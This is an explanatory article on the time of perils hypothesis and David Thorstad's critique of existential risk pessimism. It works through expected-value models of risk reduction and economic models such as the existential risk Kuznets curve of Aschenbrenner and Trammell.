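# The time of perils hypothesis and David Thorstad's critique of existential risk pessimism

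## What the time of perils hypothesis says and where it came from

The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that humanity now runs a high risk of destroying itself or permanently ruining its prospects, and that this risk will fall to a low level and stay there if humanity survives the next few centuries. A person can accept either part without the other. For example, someone may agree that nuclear weapons and engineered diseases make the present dangerous but expect later inventions to make the future at least as dangerous.

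The forecast matters because many people who study these risks think that reducing them even slightly is among the most valuable things anyone can do, since every later generation depends on humanity's survival. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think present risk is very high have no better way to defend the value of reducing it than the time of perils hypothesis, and that the usual arguments for the hypothesis are weak.

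### The basic terms

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but Ord also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. The definition excludes disasters from which humanity would eventually recover, even a new dark age.

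Per-century risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given century, provided none has happened before. Economists call the risk per unit of time a hazard rate. Cumulative risk is the chance of a catastrophe at some point over a longer period. If the per-century risk stays at 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one century, 64% of surviving two and 11% of surviving ten, so the cumulative risk over a thousand years is 89%. If the risk is instead 20% for two centuries and 0.1% per century from then on, the chance of surviving ten centuries rises to about 63%, and nearly all the danger lies in the first two. The time of perils hypothesis describes a future of this second kind. In this example, the first two centuries are the perilous period, and the 0.1% is the post-peril risk.

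For humanity to survive for long, the risk has to become very low. Ord calls this safe condition existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low" (quoted in the 2020 forum post *What is existential security*). In Ord's example, a risk of 1% per century would let humanity last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already existed. If people instead cut the risk by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The same post points out that a constant risk could also be low enough, since one in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

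The last term is expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives has an expected value of a thousand lives. Because the future could hold so many people, a small reduction in existential risk can look enormously valuable on this measure, provided the people who escape one catastrophe do not soon face another.

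### Sagan's passage

The phrase "time of perils" comes from a chapter about space travel in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan's argument for sending people to other worlds. Sagan lists dangers that humans have created, with dates. Chemists invented CFCs in the 1920s and 1930s, but no one discovered until 1974 that they attack the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, but scientists didn't understand until 1983 what a thermonuclear war would do to the whole planet. Given such delays, Sagan thinks humans have probably created other dangers they haven't discovered yet, some of them perhaps worse.

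Sagan then notes that the same technology has given humans, within the same few centuries, the power both to wipe themselves out and to leave their planet. A visitor dropped at random into Earth's history would have less than one chance in 10 million of arriving at such a moment. "Our leverage on the future is high just now," Sagan concludes, and then imagines the same sequence on many worlds. Life appears, intelligence evolves, and science gives intelligent creatures immense powers, which they can use to save lives or to take them. Some civilisations set limits on what their members may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while the others perish.

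This passage alone gives little support for a forecast, because it doesn't estimate the danger, how long the dangerous period will last or how much risk remains for civilisations that survive it. Sagan comes closer to the full hypothesis two pages later, in a reply to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III. Gott had argued that people probably do not live at a special moment in the history of their species, and had estimated from humanity's age alone that it will last between 12 and 8 million more years. Sagan answers that the present is special because people can now destroy themselves and can also, for the first time, settle elsewhere. Sagan therefore considers the short-term prospects "even bleaker" than Gott calculates and the long-term chances "even brighter", if humanity survives the short term, but admits to not knowing which effect is larger. Sagan thinks a civilisation would survive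 the dangerous period through greater wisdom and a move into space.

The often-quoted sentence about the unlucky civilisations is ungrammatical in the original ("Others are not so lucky or so prudent, perish"). Ord corrects it without saying so, and Thorstad inserts a bracketed "who". Thorstad cites page 173 of a 1997 edition, but the passage runs across pages 305 and 306, both in the original and in the Ballantine paperback of September 1997, where page 173 opens a different chapter.

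### From Parfit to Ord and MacAskill

The idea that extinction would be uniquely bad is older than the phrase "time of perils". In 1983, Sagan calculated that a stable population would produce some 500 trillion more people over ten million years, and that extinction would therefore be about a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions. A year later, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone, and judged the second many times worse. Thorstad opens *High risk, low reward* (2023) with Parfit's comparison because much of the later writing on existential risk descends from it. Both arguments depend on humanity having a long future. Sagan's 500 trillion people will exist only if humanity lasts ten million years, and it has almost no chance of doing so if the risk of extinction stays high. Both arguments therefore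 implicitly assume that the risk will fall, but neither explains how.

Ord states the assumption openly. *The Precipice* uses Sagan's passage as the epigraph to its first chapter and refers to "our time of perils" on the next page, before naming the period the Precipice. Ord dates its start to the first atomic explosion. He puts the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse during the twentieth century at about one in a hundred, and existential risk in the present century at about one in six. If humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom, Ord expects the risk to rise further in each following century. Humanity could not survive many centuries at this level of risk, so he thinks the period is "unlikely to last more than a small number of centuries".

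That inference supports only part of the hypothesis. At a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity has about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries, so a period of such danger will probably end soon, but it may end in catastrophe. Ord recognises this and says that humanity will either bring the risk down to a sustainable level or destroy itself. The claim that humanity will probably survive this period rests on other grounds, chiefly that people cause the greatest risks and so can remove them. Ord also suggests that the number of new man-made dangers may be limited, so that later centuries would have fewer to deal with.

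William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, builds the assumption into a plan. In a 2018 interview, which *What is existential security* quotes in a note, he described the first stage of a strategy for humanity as getting extinction risks "down basically to zero". In Ord's similar strategy, humanity first reaches existential security, then reflects at length on what to value, and only then tries to achieve its potential. Such plans make sense only if humanity can reach a lasting state of very low risk, which MacAskill's remark implies without argument.

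The economist Matt Clancy (2023) has since used the phrase more narrowly, to refer to a future period of heightened biological danger.

### The hinge of history

Writers often mention the time of perils alongside the "hinge of history", the claim that the present is an unusually influential time. Thorstad calls the two related and traces discussion of the hinge to Parfit's later work. *Time of perils*, an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry, likewise treats the hinge as a separate topic and refers readers to MacAskill's essay "Are we living at the hinge of history?" (2022).

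The distinction is between how much danger people face and how much influence they have. A century could be extremely dangerous but give its inhabitants little influence, if nothing they did would change the odds. It could also be highly influential without being especially dangerous, for example if people then settled on institutions that lasted for millennia. Sagan makes both claims on a single page. His remark about leverage concerns influence, and his story of the many worlds concerns danger. Ord moves from the claim about danger to the claim about influence. Asked in a 2020 interview whether humanity is close to a hinge of history, he answered that it is if the story told in *The Precipice* is roughly right, and put the chance at about three-quarters.

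The step is natural, but it depends on the forecast that risk will fall. If risk will stay high whatever anyone does now, people who avert a catastrophe this century mostly leave their successors facing the same danger, so their influence on the far future is not large.

### Thorstad's papers

Thorstad has set out the argument three times. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* appeared in March 2022 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. On 12 August 2022, Thorstad posted an adapted version under the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who hold the views in question discuss them. The journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs* published the final version, *High risk, low reward*, in 2023.

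All three discuss a tension between two claims. Existential risk pessimism holds that existential risk is very high, and Thorstad uses 20% as a working figure. The astronomical value thesis holds that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomically large expected value, far more than work on poverty or global health. Thorstad argues that on a range of models, pessimism either makes no difference to the value of reducing risk or lowers it, because a species that survives one dangerous century only to enter another has gained little time. Most people would expect pessimism to support the thesis, since a likely threat usually deserves more effort than an unlikely one. The time of perils hypothesis resolves the tension if the perilous period is short and the risk afterward is very low.

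Other critics of the astronomical value thesis reject the use of expected value, or deny that the lives of possible future people count for so much. Thorstad accepts the use of expected value and the importance of those lives for the sake of argument, and tries to persuade pessimists from premises they already hold. His conclusion is limited, since reducing existential risk might still be worthwhile even if its value isn't astronomical.

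Thorstad softened the verdict on the hypothesis from "probably false" in the working paper's abstract to "not well supported" in the journal article. The second claim is easier to defend, since Thorstad mostly finds gaps in other people's arguments and offers little direct evidence that risk will stay high. In both papers, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that artificial intelligence will end the danger, and in the forum post Thorstad criticizes only arguments that do not appeal to AI.

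### The dispute over "pessimism"

To show that pessimism is common, Thorstad cites Ord's one in six estimate of existential risk, the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% chance of a collapse of civilisation by 2100, and a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100 from participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford. These figures measure different things, since a collapse need not be permanent, but they all cover periods ending at about the same date. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA (2020) notes that Ord's numbers cover the next hundred years and quotes Ord's warning that they are meant only to be of the right order of magnitude.

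The forum post, however, defined pessimism as the view that *per-century* risk is very high, which could be read as a claim about every century. One reader objected that the people Thorstad cited had not claimed this and probably did not believe it. Thorstad agreed that the wording was misleading and that, read strictly, it made pessimism incompatible with the time of perils hypothesis, the view that pessimists were supposed to adopt. An earlier draft had defined pessimism as a view about this century alone. That definition had forced him to repeat the assumption of constant risk at every step, which was clumsy and gave away the solution too early, and readers had complained about that too. The objector suggested presenting permanent high risk as a view that someone might hold, without attributing it to Ord. The journal article returns to defining pessimism as high risk "this century" and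 introduces constant risk as a separate assumption of its first model.

The objector was right about what Ord believes. Ord calls *The Precipice* "not a pessimistic book", and in a later chapter gives humanity about a 50% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If the risk stayed at Ord's estimate for this century, one in six, the chance of survival would drop below 50% within four centuries. The two estimates are therefore consistent only if the risk falls. Together they imply a total risk of about 40% for all later centuries, if humanity survives this one.

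## What expected-value models show about high risk

Thorstad tests whether pessimism supports the astronomical value thesis with a model simple enough to work through by hand. Ord devised the model and presented it first in an unpublished draft, then in a short appendix to *The Precipice*. Tom Adamczewski wrote a longer exposition of the draft in 2017, and Thorstad at first credited the model to both of them. Adamczewski publicly declined joint credit, and *High risk, low reward* attributes the model to Ord alone.

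### The Simple Model

Thorstad's Simple Model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same existential risk, r. It also assumes that every existential catastrophe causes human extinction, so nothing of value comes after one.

To find what the future is worth, multiply the value of each century by the chance that humanity survives it, and add up the results. At a risk of 20%, this gives 0.8v + 0.64v + 0.51v and so on, which adds up to 4v. Each term is 1 − r times the one before it, and the sum of such a series is its leading term divided by r:

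value of the future = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 0.1% per century, the same formula gives 999v. A pessimist should therefore value the future far less than an optimist does, because on the pessimist's view it will probably be short.

Now suppose that people can cut this century's risk by a fraction f but cannot affect the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which together make v/r. The value of the cut is the extra chance of survival multiplied by what survival is worth:

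value of the cut = f·r × v/r = f·v

The level of risk cancels out because, when risk is higher, the same relative cut removes more risk but protects a future that is worth proportionally less. At a risk of 20%, a relative cut of 10% adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v. At a risk of 2%, the same cut adds only 0.2 points, but to the chance of a future worth 50v. Both cuts are therefore worth 0.1v.

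So in this model, a given fractional cut in risk is worth the same whether or not pessimists are right. Its value also can't exceed v, since removing all of this century's risk would add only one century's worth of life. Thorstad gives the example of cutting the risk by one trillionth. With eight billion people alive, a trillionth of a century of human existence is less than one year of one person's life, and lifting several people out of poverty could easily do more good.

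### Changing the assumptions

Thorstad then changes the assumptions one at a time, looking for a version in which pessimism and the astronomical value thesis are both true.

One change to the model is to measure cuts in percentage points, since halving a 20% risk may be much harder than halving a 2% risk. If f is now the absolute reduction in risk, with one point written as 0.01, the value of a cut is f·v/r. Going from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v. On this measure, pessimism lowers the value of cutting risk by a point, because when risk is high, humanity will probably not last long even with the cut.

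Another is to let later centuries be better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. Under linear growth, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one. Under quadratic growth it is worth 100 times as much, and under cubic growth 1,000 times. *High risk, low reward* gives these values for a 10% cut in this century's risk:

| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
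|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth raises every figure, but far more for optimists than for pessimists. At a risk of 20%, a 10% cut raises the chance of surviving this century from 80% to 82%. That is an increase of one part in forty, and the value of the entire future rises by the same proportion. The cut can therefore be worth an enormous amount only if the future is already worth an enormous amount, and a constant high risk keeps the value of the future down. Very fast growth can still overcome the risk. If value grew with the fifth power of time, the same cut would be worth about 24,000v.

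With exponential growth, the value of the cut depends on whether growth offsets the risk. If the risk is 20% per century, growth of 20% per century makes the cut worth only 0.6v, while growth of 25% per century, or about 0.22% a year, makes the future infinitely valuable. Thorstad thinks no one should expect exponential growth to continue forever. If today's average income of $12,000 per person grew by 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

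The last assumption to relax is that people can affect only their own century. Removing all risk from the next N centuries adds exactly N·v, so an institution that made humanity perfectly safe for 500 years would add 5v. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century, forever, adds f/(1 − f) × v/r. If r is 20%, a permanent 10% cut lowers it to 18% and adds five-ninths of v. A permanent 90% cut adds 45v, because at a risk of 2% per century humanity still lasts only about 50 centuries on average. The gain grows without limit as f approaches 100%, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that would remove all risk forever.

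### If the danger is temporary

The time of perils hypothesis offers pessimists a much larger gain. Thorstad models it with a risk of r for N centuries and a permanently lower one after that. Write S for the value of the safe future that follows. By the formula for the Simple Model, S is 99v if the post-peril risk is 1% and 999v if it is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by f is then worth

f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·S

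The first term is always smaller than f·v, so a very large value has to come from the second term. In the second term, f·r is the extra chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the rest of the perilous period.

Take a risk of 20% for two centuries, a post-peril risk of 0.1% and a 10% cut. The cut adds 2% to the chance of surviving this century, and humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.8 by 999v gives just under 16v, and the dangerous centuries themselves add another 0.04v. (The text of the article gives 160 centuries for this case, but the formula and the article's own table give 16.) The full table, for a 10% cut at a risk of 20%, is:

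| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

If the perilous period lasts ten centuries instead of two, the value of reducing risk falls from 16v to 2.8v, because humanity has only a 13% chance of surviving the nine dangerous centuries after this one. If the period lasts two centuries but the risk afterward is 1% per century, the value is 1.6v. The pessimists' case for reducing risk therefore depends on the danger ending soon and the later risk being very low. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the level of risk afterward hardly affects the value.

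*High risk, low reward* uses two cases to show why it matters how long a high risk lasts. In one, a person has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend but will probably live a long and happy life afterwards. It makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving the weekend. In the other, the daily 20% risk lasts a whole year. This person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

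When the perilous period is short, a higher risk makes a given fractional cut in risk more valuable, up to a point. Thorstad suggests instead that the value of reducing risk, like the value of the world itself, tends to rise as the perilous risk falls. But the main term in the value of a fractional cut contains r × (1 − r)^(N−1), where r is the risk per century during the perilous period and N is the number of perilous centuries. This rises with r until r reaches 1/N, then falls. The peak is at 50% for a perilous period of two centuries, 20% for five and 10% for ten. With two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, a 10% cut is worth about 2v if the perilous risk is 2%, 16v if it is 20% and 25v if it is 50%.

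This holds only for fractional cuts. In the same case, removing one percentage point of risk is worth about 9.8v when the risk is 2% and 8v when it is 20%, so pessimism still lowers the value, but only slightly. The relevant figure depends on whether an effort removes a given share of the risk or a given number of percentage points.

### What a "modest" value amounts to

Thorstad describes several of these results as modest, and they are modest compared with what people who accept the astronomical value thesis hope for. But they are still large in absolute terms, because v is the value of a whole century of human existence. In the Simple Model, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v, which equals ten years of life for everyone alive, or about 80 billion years of life in all. If that cut cost a trillion dollars, each year of life would cost $12.50.

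Only part of that benefit arrives in this century. At a risk of 20%, the cut adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving the century, which is worth 0.02v, or two years of life for everyone. The other 0.08v lies in later centuries. At a risk of 2%, the total is the same, but only 0.002v falls in this century. So people who care only about the present century have more reason to act when the risk is high, as common sense suggests.

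Thorstad accepts that some measures to prevent existential catastrophes may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, and he has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing such catastrophes. The models count only against the astronomical value thesis, not against this case for such measures.

### A more general model

Thorstad's calculations cover only a few possible futures and count time in whole centuries. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, sets out a more flexible model. In this model, risk and value can follow any path from year to year, and an action's effect can last any number of years. Muñoz Morán keeps the assumption that an action removes a fraction of the risk, because this builds in diminishing returns.

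Muñoz Morán supposes that existential risk is 20% over the next hundred years and then falls to 0.01% a year, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. Under these assumptions, halving the risk for five years is worth about 28.6 years of a world like the present one. If the higher risk never fell, the same reduction would be worth about 2.5 years.

The main results concern a much smaller reduction in risk, of 0.01%. If this reduction lasts one year and both risk and value are constant, it is worth f·v, where v is now the value of one year of human existence. That is 0.0001 of a year's value, or about 680,000 years of healthy life by Muñoz Morán's estimate of what a year is worth. In the time of perils scenario, the same reduction is worth about 18 times as much.

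The model also allows for several "great filters", meaning periods of unusually high risk with safer stretches in between. Thorstad's version of the time of perils hypothesis has one filter. Adding a second lowers the value of the cut in risk by only about a fifth, so the hypothesis doesn't have to be exactly true for reducing risk to be worth much more than in the Simple Model. But if risk declines gradually, at the rate Muñoz Morán chose, the cut is worth only about 5% more than under constant risk.

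Assumptions about growth matter far more. In the time of perils scenario, cubic growth makes the cut about six million times as valuable as it is with no growth. Across all the scenarios, the largest value for a one-year cut is about 100 million times the smallest. Muñoz Morán warns against placing much confidence in any single estimate.

### If later centuries are worth far more than this one

When Thorstad posted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that it badly underestimates how good later centuries could be. The reader argued that people now use so little of the sun's energy that the present century might be less than a billionth as good as what humanity could eventually achieve. The reader expected value to rise very quickly once people began to use the resources of space and then to level off, following an S-shaped (logistic) curve. *Contra Thorstad on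 the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) mentions an even larger number, a future population of 10^52 people.

Thorstad agreed that constant value is a bad assumption and said that the growth models were meant to relax it, but admitted that they did not include logistic growth. His main reply was that even an astronomically valuable future adds little expected value if humanity is unlikely enough to reach it. *High risk, low reward* adds reasons to doubt very fast growth. Demographers expect the world's population to shrink, and a spacefaring population would have to start expanding soon and put enormous effort into it, century after century, to keep growing in every direction at once.

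The strength of this reply depends mostly on how soon value rises. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century forever, and after n centuries the value of a century jumps from v to a billion v. The value that a 10% cut in this century's risk gains from the later centuries is then 0.1 × a billion × 0.8^n × v. If the jump comes after 100 centuries, this is only 0.02v, and Thorstad is right. If it comes after ten centuries, it is about 11 million v. Muñoz Morán similarly finds that, at a constant risk of 20% per century, a small cut is about 360,000 times as valuable with logistic growth as with no growth.

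In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that well-known estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are too high because they assume one generation can reduce risk for all future time, ignore other dangers, and count far more people than demographers expect. But even in that paper, at a constant risk of 20%, a population that filled the Milky Way from the start would have an expected 4 × 10^25 future lives, compared with 4 × 10^10 for ten billion people who stayed on Earth.

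Pessimists can therefore defend the astronomical value thesis by arguing either that risk will soon fall or that the value of a century will soon become enormous. The second argument also needs a forecast about the next few centuries, and pessimists would have to explain why a civilisation that had spread through space would still face a 20% risk of extinction every century.

### High risk and impatience

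In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a related conclusion without drawing on Thorstad's work. They study how the danger of extinction affects people's willingness to wait for future benefits. In their model, humanity has a constant chance M of going extinct in each period, and each person has a separate chance m of dying. Selfish people multiply the value of anything they will receive next period by (1 − M)(1 − m), because either kind of death would prevent them from enjoying it.

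If births exactly replace deaths, people who care about their descendants as much as themselves multiply future benefits only by 1 − M, because someone in the family will be there to benefit unless humanity goes extinct. Having children doesn't protect a family against extinction, so a rise in M makes people more impatient however much they care about their descendants. Growiec and Prettner infer that people who come to believe extinction is likely will have less incentive to invest in preventing it.

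The mathematics is close to that of the Simple Model, which also gives less weight to each later century because humanity may not survive to see it. But Thorstad asks what reducing risk is worth, while Growiec and Prettner ask what people will be willing to pay for. They don't model the choice to buy a particular safety measure, and they allow an important exception. People who believe a measure will work will expect a longer future once they adopt it, which makes them more willing to adopt it.

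In the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same however high the risk is. But high risk reduces the value of measures that take effect later, which include many important ones. At 20% risk per century, a cut that begins two centuries from now is worth 64% as much as the same cut today, because humanity has a 64% chance of surviving until then.

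## Whether wisdom, wealth or space settlement would lower the risk

Pessimists usually think existential risk is high because people have invented technologies powerful enough to destroy humanity. Later technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will keep rising. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad challenges pessimists to explain why people will learn to manage new technologies soon enough to keep the dangerous period short and well enough to make the later risk very low.

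One answer is that more technology doesn't have to mean more danger, because some technologies protect people. A reader of Thorstad's forum post wrote that cheap sensors, barriers and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases from spreading, that advanced technology could let neutral countries live through a nuclear winter, and that local manufacturing could help an economy regrow after a disaster. But people would have to develop and use protective technologies quickly enough to keep up with the dangerous ones. The usual reasons for expecting this are that humanity will grow wiser or richer. A separate argument is that spreading to other planets will make humanity safer.

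### Wisdom

Sagan warned that people will destroy themselves if they go on accumulating "only power and not wisdom". The time of perils hypothesis needs the further claim that wisdom will catch up with power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise during this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad accepts that this may happen but thinks such familiar, moderate trends are too weak to end the danger, and Bostrom doesn't claim that they would end it.

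Ord treats humanity as a single agent that is still young and could acquire "civilisational virtues" such as prudence, patience, compassion and unity. On this view, humanity could become more patient even if the average person did not. Thorstad replies that Ord doesn't explain why we should expect humanity to acquire these virtues, or how they would lower the risk so much.

The first is unity. A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the harm that extinction would do. If a country has 5% of the world's population, uniting it with the rest would give its government twenty times as many people to protect. Thorstad concludes that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important, which is far too little for a 200-fold fall in risk, from 20% per century to 0.1%. Only China and India have at least 5% of the world's people, though Thorstad says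 that many countries do. The factor is about 24 for the United States and more than 100 for Britain.

The estimate also leaves out the danger from rivalry between countries. Governments build nuclear arsenals mainly because they fear other governments, so a united world could be much safer even if nobody in it cared more about extinction. Unity could therefore reduce the risk by more than Thorstad's figure implies, but this is no reason to expect unity within the next few centuries.

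Thorstad's other example is patience. Short election cycles push politicians towards quick results, and people not yet born can't vote. Some countries have appointed commissioners or held citizens' assemblies to represent future generations, and these reforms have drawn more attention to climate change. But pessimists need governments to make great sacrifices for people in the distant future, and Thorstad expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

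Thorstad allows that some other virtue, or several together, might be enough to lower the risk. One reader of the forum post thought people could eventually build institutions robust enough to correct their own errors for a very long time, but believed we are nowhere near able to do so today and had not worked out the argument.

### Wealth and the Kuznets curve

The economic argument relies on people becoming richer, not wiser. Some economists think that pollution first rises and then falls as a country grows richer, a pattern they call the environmental Kuznets curve. Poor people put up with dirty air because they gain a great deal from extra consumption. As they grow richer, they gain less from consuming more and become more willing to pay for clean air.

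Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, applied this idea to existential risk. In the model that Aschenbrenner set out in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), some workers and scientists produce or improve consumer goods, while others do the same for safety measures such as pollution controls, arms treaties and laboratory protections. The risk of catastrophe at any time depends on total consumption, C, and total safety output, H:

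risk = constant × C^ε / H^β

The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it. If ε is larger than β, doubling both consumption and safety raises the risk. A society that always devoted the same share of its workers and scientists to safety would then face ever-growing risk.

Aschenbrenner expects the share to grow because, as people become richer, they value another year of life more compared with consuming more this year. They therefore move workers and scientists into safety, even if they are selfish and impatient. If ε is only moderately larger than β, risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. This path is the existential risk Kuznets curve, and its high part is a time of perils. If ε is much larger than β and research runs into steeply diminishing returns, catastrophe is unavoidable.

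Aschenbrenner (2020) reaches the same main conclusion in a later version of *Existential risk and growth*. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a similar "pivot to safety" in standard economic models and calls it consistent with the data.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but objects that it wrongly treats consumption as the source of danger. Consumption does drive climate change, but most pessimists worry more about engineered diseases and artificial intelligence, which become more dangerous as technology advances. Replacing consumption with technology in the formula might change the results, because technology also helps produce safety.

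Thorstad also objects that safety technology can be dangerous. An asteroid impact like the one that wiped out every land mammal heavier than five kilograms might kill everyone. More workers could stockpile food, but full protection would require technology for deflecting asteroids. Ord opposes developing it because people using it for mining or war might send an asteroid towards Earth. Moving researchers into safety could then increase the risk. The example shows only that this is possible, and asteroids account for very little of the risk that worries pessimists.

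Lastly, Aschenbrenner's result depends on people dividing resources between consumption and safety in the best way. Thorstad doubts that they will. Every country benefits when one country makes the world safer, so each would prefer to let others pay. Pessimists can hardly dismiss this objection, since they often complain that the world spends far too little on existential risk.

### The reworked model

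Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, replaced the model with one in which technology itself creates the danger. Philip Trammell is an economist who was then at the Global Priorities Institute. In the new model, A is the level of technology, which sets the most that people could consume, and x is the fraction of this that they actually consume:

consumption = A × x

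annual risk = constant × A^α × x^β

If x is 1, people use every technology fully. If x is 0.9, they give up a tenth of their possible consumption for safety, either by banning dangerous products or by paying for services such as pandemic monitoring. A planner chooses x at each moment, weighing present consumption against the danger of losing the future.

In the paper's main example, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology doubles the risk if x stays the same, while halving x cuts the risk to a quarter. If technology doubles and consumption stays the same, x halves and the risk falls by half overall.

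This answers Thorstad's objection about consumption, because new technology now raises the risk unless people respond. It only partly answers the objection about asteroid deflection. People can make themselves safer by banning things, without inventing anything, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is larger than α, which means that people could always reduce the risk by giving up all the extra consumption that new technology made possible. If that is false, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls towards zero. They adopt the assumption because growth could not affect survival without it. That is a good reason to study the case, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true.

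Whether people give up enough consumption depends on a number called gamma (γ), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. When γ is 1.5, an extra dollar is worth only an eighth as much to someone who consumes four times as much. The model gives three long-run outcomes:

| Gamma | Annual risk in the long run | Chance of lasting survival |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Settles at a constant level above zero | None |
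| Exactly 1 | Falls towards zero, but too slowly | None |
| Above 1 | Falls by a steady percentage each year | Above zero |

The planner gives up consumption until the benefit of consuming 1% more equals the harm of raising the risk by 1%. This harm is the current risk multiplied by the value of the future. When γ is above 1, the benefit of consuming 1% more shrinks towards zero as people grow richer, while the value of the future approaches a fixed limit. The risk must therefore shrink too for the harm to stay equal to the benefit. When γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the benefit of consumption, so the planner has no reason to keep lowering the risk.

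### What the simulation implies

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a simulation that starts in 1949. They set γ at 1.5, technological growth at 2% a year and the rate at which the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, all common values in economics. In the simulation, the risk is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at nearly 0.2% about 25 years from now and then declines, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself.

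The date of the peak is not a prediction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the simulation's settings to make risk about 0.1% today, matching a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and others to make the curve easy to see, with a peak at about that date. They also point out that people in the simulation make no sacrifices for safety until the risk peaks, which they consider unappealing. A different formula could change this without affecting the long-run results.

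The decline is very slow. In the long run, the risk changes each year by

−(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) × the growth rate of technology

With the simulation's settings, this is a fall of only 0.4% a year, so the risk halves about every 170 years and would take about 1,200 years after the peak to reach 0.1% per century. Of the 35% chance of catastrophe, only about three percentage points come before the peak. The perilous period in this model therefore lasts many centuries, much longer than most pessimists have in mind.

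Even a slow decline in risk can make reducing it enormously valuable. In the new model, the risk keeps falling, so averting a catastrophe today gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving until a natural disaster ends it. Thorstad instead assumes that the risk stays at 20% until the perilous period ends. If the new model is right, pessimists can place a high value on reducing risk without expecting the danger to end quickly, provided it declines steadily from a moderate peak.

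### If policy is far from optimal

The new model still assumes that people balance consumption and safety optimally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that current policy is far from optimal even for people who discount the future heavily. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety improves on a fixed schedule. In that example, risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving if technology advances slowly, but faster progress makes catastrophe certain.

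In a forum discussion of the earlier model, one reader argued that assuming optimal choice removes nearly all of the problem, because a world that chose its policies optimally would have no nuclear arsenals and would have stopped COVID-19 at the start. Another participant replied that neglect of future generations matters more than conflict between countries. The United States might spend ten times as much on safety if it cared equally about everyone alive, but it would spend many times more than that if it gave future people full weight.

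In the new model, failures of cooperation alone could be disastrous. Suppose the world consists of twenty equal countries, each choosing its own x and caring only about its own citizens. Each bears the full burden of its sacrifices but receives only a twentieth of the benefit. If everything else in the simulation stays the same, the equations imply that countries start making sacrifices about a century later, when the risk has reached about 1.5% a year. The chance of lasting survival then falls from 65% to below 5%. Thorstad is right that a twentyfold change in how much governments care could not end the danger by itself, but in this model it largely determines whether growing wealth can end it.

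The 2024 version of the paper argued that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk, because people spend less time at each dangerous stage and become willing to pay for safety sooner. In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, dated 23 December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) focus instead on what rate of progress would make the total risk lowest, and answer that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". If existing technologies carry any constant risk, a permanent halt to progress makes catastrophe certain in the end, though earlier studies often treated a halt as perfectly safe.

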